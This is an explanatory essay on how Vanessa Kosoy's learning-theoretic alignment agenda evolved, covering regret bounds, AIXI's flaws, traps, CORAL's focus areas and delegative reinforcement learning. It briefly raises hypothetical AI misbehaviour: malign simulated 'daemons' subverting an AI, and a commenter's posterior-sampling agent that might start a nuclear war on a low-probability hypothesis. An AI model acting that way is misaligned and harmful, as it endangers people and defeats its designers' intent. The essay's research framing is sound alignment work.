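# How the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda's research plans changed from 2018 to 2025

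## What is the learning-theoretic agenda, and what ideas does it start from?

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough that a researcher could prove, from stated assumptions, that a design for a powerful AI is aligned. Vanessa Kosoy set out the programme in a 2018 essay and has restated it several times since. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a course description for trainee alignment researchers, names two tools the agenda uses: computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs, and algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of the shortest description of an object.

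The group behind the agenda is small. Kosoy, a former algorithm engineer, is research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), director of AI research at a non-profit called ALTER, and a PhD student at the Technion in Israel. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated request for money to hire a third researcher, lists Alexander "Diffractor" Appel as CORAL's only other member. The request raised nothing, though the group had spent about $400,000 from other funders in the preceding year. Students join for a few months at a time, many through MATS, and one from the Winter 2022 cohort stayed on in a long-term post (Kosoy, *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, 2023). In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy invited applications for a summer programme with two to four places, then cancelled it for lack of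 funding.

### Why proofs as well as experiments

Kosoy uses the word "agent" for any system that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world and uses the model to make long-term plans. This includes humans and would include aliens. The agenda focuses on agents because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) attributes the danger to AIs that plan towards goals nobody intended. Kosoy expects the remedy to be an agent too, an AI capable enough to protect humanity from the dangerous ones.

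In an interview with Will Petillo in December 2023, she said her main reason for not relying on experiment alone is that a measured trend can break. Behaviour may change abruptly at some larger scale, or developers may switch to a different algorithm, and without a theory nobody can tell how far the old measurements still apply. She also thinks AI is unusually well suited to theory, because an algorithm is a mathematical object that a theorist can study without waiting for data.

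A proof would still leave doubt about its assumptions, but people could examine those one at a time. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. Checking that the assumptions hold for a real AI might require knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology, and experiments would clearly help. Kosoy told Petillo that the field needs both theory and experiments, but that theory was lagging behind. She planned to start her own experimental group but had not yet done so.

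Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, has no adequate mathematical theory, which is a problem for this approach. Kosoy sees three ways around this problem. Theorists may eventually explain deep learning and combine that explanation with the theory of agents. The theory of agents may lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning. If neither happens, engineers could build systems by analogy with simpler algorithms that have proofs of alignment, much as deep Q-learning, a neural-network method, imitates the well-understood Q-learning.

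All of this takes time, and Kosoy disagrees with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long funded her, about how much is left. MIRI turned to outreach and policy because its leaders expect dangerous AI to arrive before a theory is ready. In 2023 Kosoy thought dangerous AI was still multiple decades away, and she argues that successful regulation only provides more time, which somebody then has to use. One reviewer of her 2023 report called the agenda underrated, arguing that automated alignment researchers, if they arrive, will need well-posed problems such as Kosoy's to work on. Another thought that agendas built on automating research were more promising. These positions seem less opposed than they sound, since precise open problems become more valuable if machines can do the proving.

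### Agents, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is the part of learning theory closest to Kosoy's picture of an agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history of actions and observations. The environment is a similar rule that gives the next observation and reward, or their probabilities, based on the history and the agent's latest action.

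The textbook environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. For example, a lift is an MDP if its next floor depends only on its current floor and the button someone presses.

A learning agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing a possible environment. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any evidence comes in, and it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted its observations well. A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher average reward across the hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

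Good performance on average is compatible with disaster in a particular world. Regret measures what happens in one world at a time. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. Then

regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ)

The first term is what an agent would earn if it knew μ from the start, so regret is the cost of ignorance and can never be negative. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this cost. The useful ones grow more slowly than time. If regret after T steps is at most proportional to √T, the loss per step is at most proportional to 1/√T and shrinks towards zero. A class of environments is learnable when a single learning method achieves vanishing loss per step in every member of the class. (Work on the agenda often uses a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t. Learnability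 then means that suitably scaled regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, that is, as the agent becomes more patient.)

For a current example, take *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In posterior sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its present beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an episode of H steps, updates its beliefs and draws again. With S states, A actions and K episodes, the theorem caps the regret, for every prior, at

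C·√(S·A·H³·K·β·L) + C·S²·A·H²·β·L

where C is a constant and β and L are slowly growing factors. The number of episodes enters the main term under a square root, so four times as many episodes roughly double the total regret and halve the regret per episode.

The cap applies to Bayesian regret, the average over the prior. It still limits regret in any single world, because regret is never negative, so a world with prior weight w can have at most 1/w times the average. A more important limitation is that the world resets after each episode of H steps, so no mistake can lose more than one episode's reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that many standard algorithms make a comparable assumption, that the environment is an ergodic MDP, in which, roughly, every state always remains reachable.

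### AIXI

By contrast, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It doesn't assume a small state space or resets. To handle this enormous set of hypotheses, it uses Occam's razor, giving simpler hypotheses more credence.

The Solomonoff prior makes the principle exact. The description complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and the prior weight of μ is roughly 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit halves the weight. Compare the hypothesis that the sun rises every day with the hypothesis that it rises every day until day 10,000 and then stops. Both fit the first 9,999 days equally well. But the second program has to contain the number 10,000, which takes some 14 more bits, so it starts with a weight about 16,000 times smaller. AIXI combines this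 prior with the maximisation of expected utility (here, total reward) and follows the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. Kosoy starts from it because it formalizes each part of the informal idea of an agent: Bayesian updating for learning from ignorance, the Solomonoff prior for sophisticated models, and expected utility for planning. She does not consider the reliance on expected utility a problem to be solved. She thinks the best defence of expected utility is the amount of successful theory built on it, from control theory to game theory.

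No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs in its prior never halt and no general method can tell which ones. Even a single hypothesis can take an arbitrarily large amount of computation. The number of hypotheses is not the obstacle, as Kosoy explained to Petillo, since efficient algorithms can learn MDPs even though there are exponentially many with n states. A working AIXI would also be unsafe, because it would pursue whatever utility function it had, and specifying the right one is itself a hard problem.

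The agenda therefore starts from two incomplete theories. The theory of small MDPs has regret bounds and fast algorithms, but it usually has no form of Occam's razor and cannot describe anything as rich as the real world. AIXI can describe almost anything but has no regret bound.

### Two buttons

A simple example shows why AIXI has no regret bound. An agent is in a room with two buttons and must press one of them at the first step. In world 1, button A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and button B leads to a reward of 0 at every later step. In world 2, the buttons are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in before it chooses.

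Let p be the probability that the agent presses A. It has seen nothing that could distinguish the worlds, so p is the same in both. Over the next 1,000 steps the best policy earns 1,000 in either world, which gives

regret in world 1 = 1,000 × (1 − p)

regret in world 2 = 1,000 × p

The two regrets always add up to 1,000. An agent that flips a fair coin (p = 0.5) has a regret of 500 in each world, and one that chooses A with p = 0.9 has a regret of 100 in world 1 and 900 in world 2. No choice of p brings both below 500, or below 500,000 over a million steps. The regret per step never shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the pair of worlds is not learnable, although each is trivially learnable on its own. Both worlds are very simple programs, so AIXI's hypotheses include them. Kosoy uses a pair of this kind to show that no regret bound can cover all computable environments.

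If the agent can change its mind, it can press A, see a reward of 0, and switch to B, losing only one point however long the run lasts. A trap is an irreversible event after which an agent can never again come close to the best achievable reward. A bad end that comes whatever the agent does, such as the death of the last star, is not a trap, because no policy avoids it. There would also be no trap if a coin toss inside a single world decided which button was good, even if the choice were permanent, because an agent that knew everything about that world except the result of the toss could still expect only half the reward.

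One way around this problem is to give up regret bounds and require only Bayes-optimality. If the agent gives world 1 a weight of 60% and world 2 a weight of 40%, it should press A, and it remains Bayes-optimal even if it loses everything in world 2. Kosoy objects that people live in one universe, not in an average over many, and that there is no particular reason to expect a Bayes-optimal agent to do well in that one. She also points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they turned out to be able to write code and design rockets. To her, this suggests some guarantee that holds in each world individually. Bayes-optimality is also hard to compute. Once traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible for large problems), even with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

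The two-button example shows that a theory of learning needs either an assumption that rules out such cases or outside help, for instance from an advisor who already knows which button is safe. A commenter on the 2023 report objected that real traps usually come with warning signs, and that scientists who suspect a danger look for an easy, safe experiment that bears on it. The commenter acknowledged that this works only in a universe with strong regularities, which the two-button example lacks.

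Ruling out traps would still not be enough, because a world that is simple in Solomonoff's sense can take a long time to learn. Kosoy describes a world in which the agent types a password bit by bit, starts again after each wrong attempt, and receives a reward only after the right one. Nothing in this world is irreversible. With a 20-bit password, the world's description needs little more than those 20 bits, and its diameter, the time it takes to travel between the two states furthest apart, is about 40 steps. But there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, and an agent that tries them in turn needs some ten million steps on average. A 40-bit password doubles the description complexity and the diameter but makes the search about two million times longer. The example therefore rules out a regret bound that depends only moderately on those two quantities.

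### The documents

Kosoy tries to address these difficulties in six documents. They differ in kind, which affects how reliably they can be compared. The 2018 essay and the 2023 status report are long expositions of the whole programme. Kosoy's review of the status report is a short update, written for a yearly vote on older posts on the forum LessWrong. The two project lists, from 2025 and 2026, offer topics that a student could finish in a few months, so a topic may be missing because it is too large. Kosoy also warns that the first list is neither exhaustive nor precise. The funding summary is brief too, but it states the group's main focus areas, so it is better evidence of priorities than the project lists.

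| Document | Date |
|---|---|
| Kosoy's original essay | 2018 |
| Status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* | 19 April 2023 |
| Kosoy's review of the status report | undated, probably winter 2024–25 |
| Project list for Kosoy's planned mentorship programme | 16 February 2025 |
| Project list for a summer fellowship | 14 January 2026 |
| Funding summary by Kosoy | undated, online by March 2026 |

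## What did each published plan contain, and what stayed the same?

In the 2018 essay, Kosoy asks whether a mathematical theory of intelligence is possible. Many things have no such theory, such as Rococo architecture, and nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She conjectures that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories, and that intelligence is a natural concept because it so strongly influences what happens in the physical universe.

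Kosoy makes a qualified version of the same conjecture about human values. She expects them to be well defined in the same way as the sun's centre of mass. Astronomers use it without trouble, even though its exact position depends on which particles count as part of the sun. She expects human values to be defined precisely enough to design an AI around, and doesn't think the remaining ambiguity would matter much morally.

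### The 2018 essay: four flaws and four parts

Kosoy lists four flaws in AIXI. It has no regret bound, because its hypotheses include traps such as the two buttons. It also assumes that nothing in the environment can change the agent's own algorithm, although an intruder could break into a robot's computer and rewrite its software. Kosoy calls this assumption Cartesian duality. Another flaw, which she calls irreflexivity, is that AIXI considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing a second AIXI. A less powerful agent has a similar problem, because it can only use hypotheses simpler than itself, while the universe around it is more complex.

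The last flaw is that AIXI seems to fail at puzzles like Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if she expects the player to take that box alone and leave a small, visible sum. AIXI appears to take both, since its choice cannot change what is already in the box. Kosoy was less worried about this flaw because, if the game repeats, AIXI will see that the box is full whenever it leaves the small sum, and will learn to leave it. She expected most other puzzles of this kind to disappear once theorists had solved irreflexivity and worked out how to treat value learning and self-modification.

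The programme has four parts. One is universal reinforcement learning, the core theory of agents. Its goal is a performance guarantee strong and general enough to serve as a definition of intelligence. To reach it, Kosoy wanted to solve the problems of irreflexivity and traps, find the right prior, and prove regret bounds that exploit the layered structure of the world. For example, physicists could study large objects before anyone had thought of string theory, and a learner should be able to benefit from the same separation of scales.

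The part on value learning protocols covers how an AI could learn what people want. A person could write down the goal, send a reward signal, explain the goal in ordinary language, or demonstrate it. Kosoy also considers, mainly as a thought experiment, an AI that receives a complete specification of a human brain. The next part, "Taming daemons", deals with malign agents that the AI simulates while reasoning and that could subvert it. The part on recursive self-improvement covers whether an AI that improves its own design could gain capabilities extremely fast. Kosoy thought this idea had little rigorous support so far and gave it low priority.

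Regret bounds connect the four parts. A regret bound limits how much reward the AI can lose, so if the reward represents what the user wants, it also limits how badly the AI can fail the user. This is nontrivial because in some of Kosoy's protocols the AI cannot see the true reward at every step and has to learn about it from a person. She expected the same kind of theorem to cover daemons that act through the AI's ordinary outputs, and a bad self-modification would count as another trap.

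Kosoy also proposed that theorists first find out how much data an agent needs, ignoring computing time, then look for "weakly feasible" algorithms, and only then for "strongly feasible" ones. A weakly feasible algorithm may take time that grows with the number of hypotheses. If the hypotheses are programs, it can handle those of 20 bits, of which there are about a million, but never those of 300 bits, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The time a strongly feasible algorithm takes grows only as some power of the program's length. If the power is 2, going from 20 bits to 300 multiplies the time by 225.

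In 2018, theorists had strongly feasible algorithms with guarantees only for narrow cases such as small MDPs. Kosoy was willing to accept this limitation for a while, as long as a solution looked like it might work in realistic cases. Her precedent was deep learning, where engineers routinely train neural networks successfully even though learning one exactly is NP-complete in general.

She wrote that the order of the plan's questions was liable to change significantly, and that she expected new results to change the entire breakdown. She thought only the high-level principles had a good chance of surviving.

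### The 2023 report: five problems and eighteen directions

By April 2023 the breakdown had changed. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mostly stands by the philosophy of the 2018 essay but reports new results and "slightly different priorities". She also wrote the new account because most of the agenda's output was technical and she kept having to explain its purpose in private, and because people tended to confuse the agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent plans for the worst case.

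Kosoy replaced the four parts with two. The foundational part is the theory of agents, and the applied part uses that theory to study alignment. The foundational part has five key problems, each a shortcoming of AIXI or of what theorists know about agents like it:

1. Computational resource constraints. Real agents have limited computing power, and the priors that are known to allow efficient learning are too poor to describe the real world.
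2. Frequentist guarantees. AIXI does well on average over many worlds, but a theory should also show how well an agent does in each particular world. The obstacles are traps, password-guessing worlds, nonrealizability (the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses) and the presence of other agents.
3. Value ontology. AIXI's goals depend only on what it observes, whereas a person can care about how many people have malaria.
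4. Cartesian privilege. AIXI prefers simple descriptions of its own actions and observations, whereas physicists look for simple laws of the universe.
5. Descriptive agent theory. AIXI is a model of an ideal agent, but researchers also need a way to recognize imperfect agents, such as humans, and to work out what they want.

Kosoy sorts eighteen research directions by the main problem each addresses, although many are relevant to several. The table describes them in plain words and includes the progress she listed in her later review.

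| Target | Directions in 2023 | Progress in Kosoy's review |
|---|---|---|
| A rich but efficient prior (problem 1) | 1. languages for describing a world built from parts; 2. theory of deep learning | an article on one such language, a draft on another, a paper on the way |
| Nonrealizability (problem 2) | 3. infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning; 4. guarantees that come from simplicity priors; 5. convergence to the hypothesis closest to the truth | a paper on a simple infra-Bayesian learning problem, substantial progress on regret bounds |
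| Traps (problems 1 and 2) | 6. agents that learn by running programs; 7. approximating the Bayes-optimal policy; 8. starting from safe actions and discovering more | several developments in direction 6, in-depth analysis pending |
| Better regret bounds (problem 2) | 9. learning an unknown set of states; 10. worlds with a background the agent cannot affect; 11. a standard measure of how hard a class of worlds is to learn; 12. bounds that treat a password as pure chance | none listed |
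| Several agents (problem 2) | 13. large populations of randomly matched learners; 14. players who choose better options more often, but not always; 15. players who are copies of one another | a new approach, infra-Bayesian haggling |
| Value ontology (problem 3) | 16. rewards the agent cannot observe | research under way |
| Descriptive agent theory (problem 5) | 17. a measure of how far a policy pursues goals | none listed |
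| Cartesian privilege (problem 4) | 18. infra-Bayesian physicalism | an article on quantum mechanics, a proposed solution to the framework's biggest problem |

Despite the blank for directions 9 to 12, researchers had worked on at least two of them. Kosoy had warned that these directions carried a high risk of overlooking known results. She later added corrections saying that other researchers had already studied direction 9 under another name and that another group had made significant progress on direction 11.

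People often asked Kosoy why a particular item on the list matters for alignment. Her general answer is that any fundamental question about agents matters. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity. An AI that has it, without anyone knowing why or how, is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make the designers miss it.

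This argument explains why the list is so long, but doesn't help rank its items. It also seems too strong, since some things nobody understands may turn out to be harmless. Kosoy used other criteria to set priorities. She ranked the theory of deep learning lower because many academics already work on it, and because a breakthrough could speed up AI capabilities. She gave direction 11 a somewhat lower priority, also because of academic interest in it.

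The whole foundational part comes before the applied part. The applied part mainly consists of physicalist superimitation (PSI), a proposed protocol in which an AI identifies its user, infers the user's goals and pursues them better than the user could. Kosoy considers the case for a general theory of agents much more robust than the case for PSI. She expects the theory to help analyse rival proposals too, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge.

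Kosoy also wanted to attract researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy thought this was not at all true of her programme, which had many concrete problems that people could work on in parallel. Work over the next year and a half gives her view some support. Gergely Szűcs wrote about quantum mechanics, Hanna Gabor about haggling and Ali Cataltepe about computing time in one of the compositional languages, while Appel worked on regret bounds. These topics are separate, and nothing suggests that anyone had to wait for anyone else.

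But the directions become less independent later on. Infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on metacognitive agents (direction 6). The measure in direction 17 will eventually need the prior from direction 1, and PSI needs both the measure and physicalism. Kosoy expects that successful directions will have to merge into a unified theory. Extra people may help much less with merging them than with the early steps.

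### The review, the project list and the funding summary

Kosoy must have written her undated review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* between 27 October 2024, when the video lectures she mentions came out, and 6 February 2025, when LessWrong published the results of the vote. She promises two papers in the review, and both appear in her list of posts. One, from April 2025, is on infra-Bayesian regret bounds, and the other, from June, is on "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once.

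In the review, Kosoy calls the framework of metacognitive agents increasingly important. She considers haggling, which did not exist when she wrote the 2023 report, the most promising direction for systems with several agents. Her own work was on compositional languages, where she had some preliminary results but describes the problem as "still very much open".

The mentorship call of February 2025 originally listed no projects. Kosoy added nine examples after a reader asked to see some before applying. They include metacognitive agents, compositional control theory, string machines (one of the compositional languages) and several questions about infra-Bayesian theory. Two more projects are on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agents that a selection process tends to produce, and one is on the bridge transform, a construction from infra-Bayesian physicalism.

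A typical project would take an idea that existed only in outline, explain it in more detail or more rigorously, and perhaps prove some basic results. An idea could therefore be missing because somebody had already written it up.

In the funding summary, Kosoy names CORAL's three "main focus areas":

- Compositional learning theory would explain how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is built from parts, and so learn with exponentially less data and computation.
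- Metacognitive agents can run programs and form beliefs about computations. Kosoy expects the theory to explain symbolic reasoning and how agents can cope with traps, among other things.
- Multi-agency covers several attempts to use infra-Bayesianism for situations in which an agent faces others as complex as itself.

These are the topics she had singled out in the review. The request had closed by 17 March 2026, so Kosoy wrote the summary before then. The grant would have paid the new researcher for about a year. The money the group had spent in the preceding year came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government funder), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery, and grants that MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave to Kosoy personally. Kosoy acknowledged that the project could fail if the group didn't find a suitable researcher, hired somebody without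 enough skill, or chose an unproductive research direction.

### How the plans correspond

The next table matches the plans by subject. The correspondence is loose in places, because Kosoy divided the work differently each time.

| 2018 essay | 2023 report | CORAL's focus areas |
|---|---|---|
| Universal reinforcement learning: irreflexivity | problem 2 (nonrealizability, several agents) | multi-agency |
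| Universal reinforcement learning: traps | problems 1 and 2 | metacognitive agents |
| Universal reinforcement learning: layered structure, universal prior | problem 1 | compositional learning theory |
| Universal reinforcement learning: Cartesian duality | problem 4 | none |
| Value learning protocols | problems 3 and 5, applied part | none, but Kosoy names PSI as a candidate protocol |
| Taming daemons | problem 4, applied part | none |
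| Recursive self-improvement | no problem of its own, but part of the motivation for direction 6 | metacognitive agents |

All three focus areas go back to universal reinforcement learning. The 2018 topics closest to alignment, value learning and daemons, have no focus area of their own. The other documents don't support reading this as a move away from alignment towards a pure theory of agents. Kosoy already gave the foundations priority in 2023, and she still mentions PSI in the funding summary. The February 2025 project list included physicalism and selection theorems, which PSI would draw on. The review mentions current work on rewards the agent cannot observe. The group has two people and three focus areas, so a short summary has to leave out most of its agenda.

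It is harder to tell whether the agenda dropped delegation. In 2018, Kosoy's main tool against traps was a protocol in which the AI can hand control to a human advisor and learn from the advisor which actions are safe. It is not among the eighteen directions, the nine project examples or the three focus areas. But the eighteen directions cover only the foundational part, so a protocol for learning from a human might not have been on that list anyway.

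Recursive self-improvement and deep learning both regained some importance. Kosoy gave recursive self-improvement low priority in 2018 and did not list it as a separate problem in 2023. In the funding summary, she expects the theory of metacognitive agents to produce a formal account of it, among other results. She still does not list deep learning theory as a focus area, but she now thinks that compositional learning theory may explain why deep learning generalizes so well, or else lead to competitive algorithms with guarantees.

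### What stayed the same

The forecast of 2018 was largely right. The breakdown changed and the principles survived, although one of them became looser.

The demand for rigour appears in every long document. In 2018 Kosoy wanted every mathematical assumption to be either proved or supported by strong evidence, as the well-known conjectures of complexity theory are. She had doubts about extrapolating from experiments, and she also argued that humanity may get only one attempt and that the stakes are enormous. She accepted that a risk analysis would need some numbers that no theorem can supply, and suggested estimating them from evolution, brain research, physics and experiments with weak AI. In the funding summary the goal is still to prove that alignment protocols work "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

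Her standard for the finished system has become less strict, however. In 2018 she allowed heuristics (rules of thumb without a proof) only if they could not invalidate the assumptions of the risk analysis, so that a failed heuristic would leave the AI weak but not misaligned. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she also considers a system based only loosely on the formal model, if its builders can argue convincingly that the differences don't matter. Such an argument is weaker than a proof, and Kosoy does not explain how anyone would check it.

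Kosoy also continued to put guarantees before algorithms. In 2018 she described any particular algorithm as mostly a tool for showing that some guarantee is achievable, and she was willing to discard algorithms. Her 2023 description of PSI likewise specifies what the AI should optimize and leaves the algorithm for later. She also still leaves computational efficiency for later, even though computational constraints are now problem 1. For one of the compositional languages, she wants regret bounds with arbitrary algorithms first and with efficient ones afterwards. For PSI, she would begin with models that need only be computable, or perhaps not even that, and then tighten the limits on computing time step by step.

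This follows a method Kosoy calls successive approximation. A theorist starts with a grossly oversimplified model that captures something essential, solves the problem in that model, and then challenges its assumptions. For example, Kosoy treats each human as a single agent with one set of goals. She knows that a model of several competing agents may describe people better, but she would give up the simple model only after researchers understood it well and it had clearly proved inadequate.

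### Objections to the method

Kosoy's approach assumes that intelligence has a simple core that a theory can capture. A commenter on the 2018 essay doubted this, because evolution built the human brain by trial and error and the result looks like "an enormous kludge of heuristics". Kosoy replied that a simple core could be buried in the kludge. If a simple general algorithm exists, trial and error on the problems of prehistoric life had a reasonable chance of finding it because it is simple. Kosoy argued that if intelligence were just a collection of unrelated tricks, trial and error should have produced almost nothing but tricks for prehistoric problems, which would make it hard to explain how humans landed on the moon.

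Another commenter suggested an intermediate position, that intelligence might consist of many innovations that each help a little with a broad range of tasks. The commenter compared this to the human body, because no simple core explains everything people can do with it. Kosoy disagreed about the body, arguing that a spine, jointed arms and legs, and hands with fingers are probably enough for almost everything people do with their bodies, and that the rest makes it more efficient. She found the suggestion plausible for intelligence but expected only a few of the innovations to matter for qualitative results, such as whether computing time grows polynomially.

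This answer fits the theorems the agenda has produced so far, which tend to ignore constant factors. It is less convincing for the agenda's long-term goal of estimating how likely a given AI is to be misaligned, because details that a qualitative theory ignores could easily change the estimate. However, Kosoy was less sure that a simple algorithm exists than that a theory is possible, and she expected the theory to show whether such an algorithm exists.

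A longer exchange was about whether to start from guarantees at all. One commenter preferred something closer to AIXI, with a fixed prior that suits our world and no promise about other worlds. The commenter thought learning theory might help people choose the prior but would not directly produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with big decisions. Kosoy objected that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. For example, an agent might think it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. Because this hypothesis is simple, it has a fair amount of weight, so the agent will never lift the arm and find out that it was wrong. Kosoy thinks rational agents need a certain optimism. The first scientists to experiment with electricity arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world.

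The commenter answered that evolution tries out many simple priors, so it is no coincidence that humans ended up with a good one. But the commenter came to agree that we still need to explain why any simple prior works well in our universe for agents with limited computing power. That left a much smaller disagreement about whether the explanation should take the form of a regret bound.

The same commenter also thought that an agent with such a guarantee would be dangerous. For example, if an agent that uses posterior sampling gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would do more good than harm, it has a 5% chance of starting a war every time it draws a hypothesis to act on. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard this hypothesis early, because its initial, peaceful policy would lose value much faster if the hypothesis were true, but she had no theorem for this.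 When she sketched a prior that favours worlds in which learning is possible, the commenter called it a hack, since the agent would assume that the world is favourable without understanding why. The objection seems right about the sketch, and Kosoy accepted that the commenter's alternative principles, taken from features of actual physics, were reasonable overall.

### Automated research and the shortage of researchers

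The reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* were more concerned with whether the agenda is a good use of effort when AI may soon do alignment research itself. One reviewer, who called it underrated, had referred mathematicians to the report and saw possible links between its compositional languages and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to neural networks. Another preferred agendas based on automation but liked this one's aesthetics and thought it fitted future AI capabilities surprisingly well. A third wanted Kosoy's work combined with more practical approaches, such as AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned.

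Kosoy's position in the mentorship call is close to the third reviewer's, except that she puts her own agenda at the centre. She calls it "our last best chance" for solving the technical problem, and considers other agendas useful mostly to the extent that researchers can combine them with hers.

In the review, Kosoy repeated that the agenda had more open problems than researchers, and that the number of competent researchers was the bottleneck. Money was at least as scarce, since neither the 2025 programme nor the request for a third researcher was funded. Kosoy also described interest in the programme as modest and asked people who had decided against applying why they had done so.

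Theorem-proving AI could relieve the shortage, but probably more in some research directions than in others. Some open questions in the 2023 report are ready for a machine to work on, such as Kosoy's question of whether finding the Bayes-optimal policy is even harder than the known NP-hardness result implies. Other directions still lack a definition, so someone would have to propose a language for describing the world before anyone could prove that it is both rich and efficient.

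Even a precise conjecture may need a person's judgement. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour nearly determines its utility function. A reader asked whether one could change the utility of situations the agent never gets into, and Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture false. A machine might well have found the counterexample sooner, but somebody still had to decide which weaker statement was worth proving, and that depends on what an alignment protocol needs to know about its user.

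## How was delegation meant to keep a learning agent safe?

In the room with two buttons, the agent doesn't have to guess if an advisor who knows the right button can step in. Delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) is a protocol based on this idea. In 2018 Kosoy relied on DRL to protect against traps, and also in her plans for value learning, daemons and self-modification.

The usual regret bounds assume episodes or a world without traps, so they don't help here. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that algorithms with such guarantees typically explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across. This is unacceptable for an AI that performs surgery or steers a spaceship, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters. Asking a person for help was an old idea in reinforcement learning, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for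 it.

### Acting or delegating

The agent and the advisor can take the same actions, and an action has the same effect whichever of them chooses it. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees both that action and the state that follows.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in every state, so the agent can learn about the world from the advisor's choices. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", meaning that in every state they avoid all actions that reduce the reward achievable in the long run, and take one of the best long-term actions with a probability above ε. If ε is 10%, the advisor can be quite incompetent, as long as they never make a disastrous choice.

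The agent uses a cautious form of posterior sampling:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best plan for that hypothesis for the next T steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action that passes is safe provided that the true hypothesis is still on the list.
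3. If the action passes, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs after every step and strikes off any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent rules out the hypothesis it is acting on, then for the rest of the T steps it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

Suppose the agent in the two-button room draws world 1, where A is the good button. In world 2 a sane advisor would never press A, so A fails the check and the agent delegates. The advisor presses A, which reduces the probability of world 2 to zero, so the agent learns which world it is in after one delegation.

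Delegation becomes rare because the agent learns something each time. When it delegates an action from its plan, two hypotheses on its list disagree about the advisor. Under the first, the advisor takes this action more than ε of the time, and under the second, the advisor never takes it. If the advisor takes the action, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis. If the advisor does something else, the first becomes less likely. If ε is 10% and the hypotheses otherwise agree, 44 delegations in which the advisor never takes the action make the first hypothesis about 100 times less likely relative to the second. A finite list contains only a limited amount to learn, so the agent eventually has little need to delegate.

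### The regret bound

Kosoy scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's discount factor is γ, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps it looks ahead, its horizon. If γ is close enough to 1, and η and T have suitable values, the regret in every world on the list is at most

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a mistake can be when it isn't fatal, and C is a constant. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound to a tenth. The number of delegations grows about tenfold over the same range, so the advisor handles a shrinking share of the steps. (There is a small probability that the agent delegates more than this, and it also shrinks as the horizon grows.)

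The fourth root comes from a compromise in choosing η and T. A high threshold η makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis, while a low one leaves more hypotheses to ask about. With a large T, the agent changes plans less often, which reduces one source of error, but it spends more time on a wrong plan. Kosoy lets η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow at the inverse rate, so that every source of error shrinks equally fast. Because both settings depend on γ, somebody has to set the algorithm for a particular horizon in advance.

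The agent could not achieve this by always delegating. In a world where every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane, and an agent that always delegated to this advisor would keep losing the same share of the reward. The agent in the theorem therefore ends up better than its advisor, and it can complete plans the advisor almost never would. An advisor who takes the best action one time in ten gets ten steps in a row right only once in ten billion attempts, but the agent can learn each step separately.

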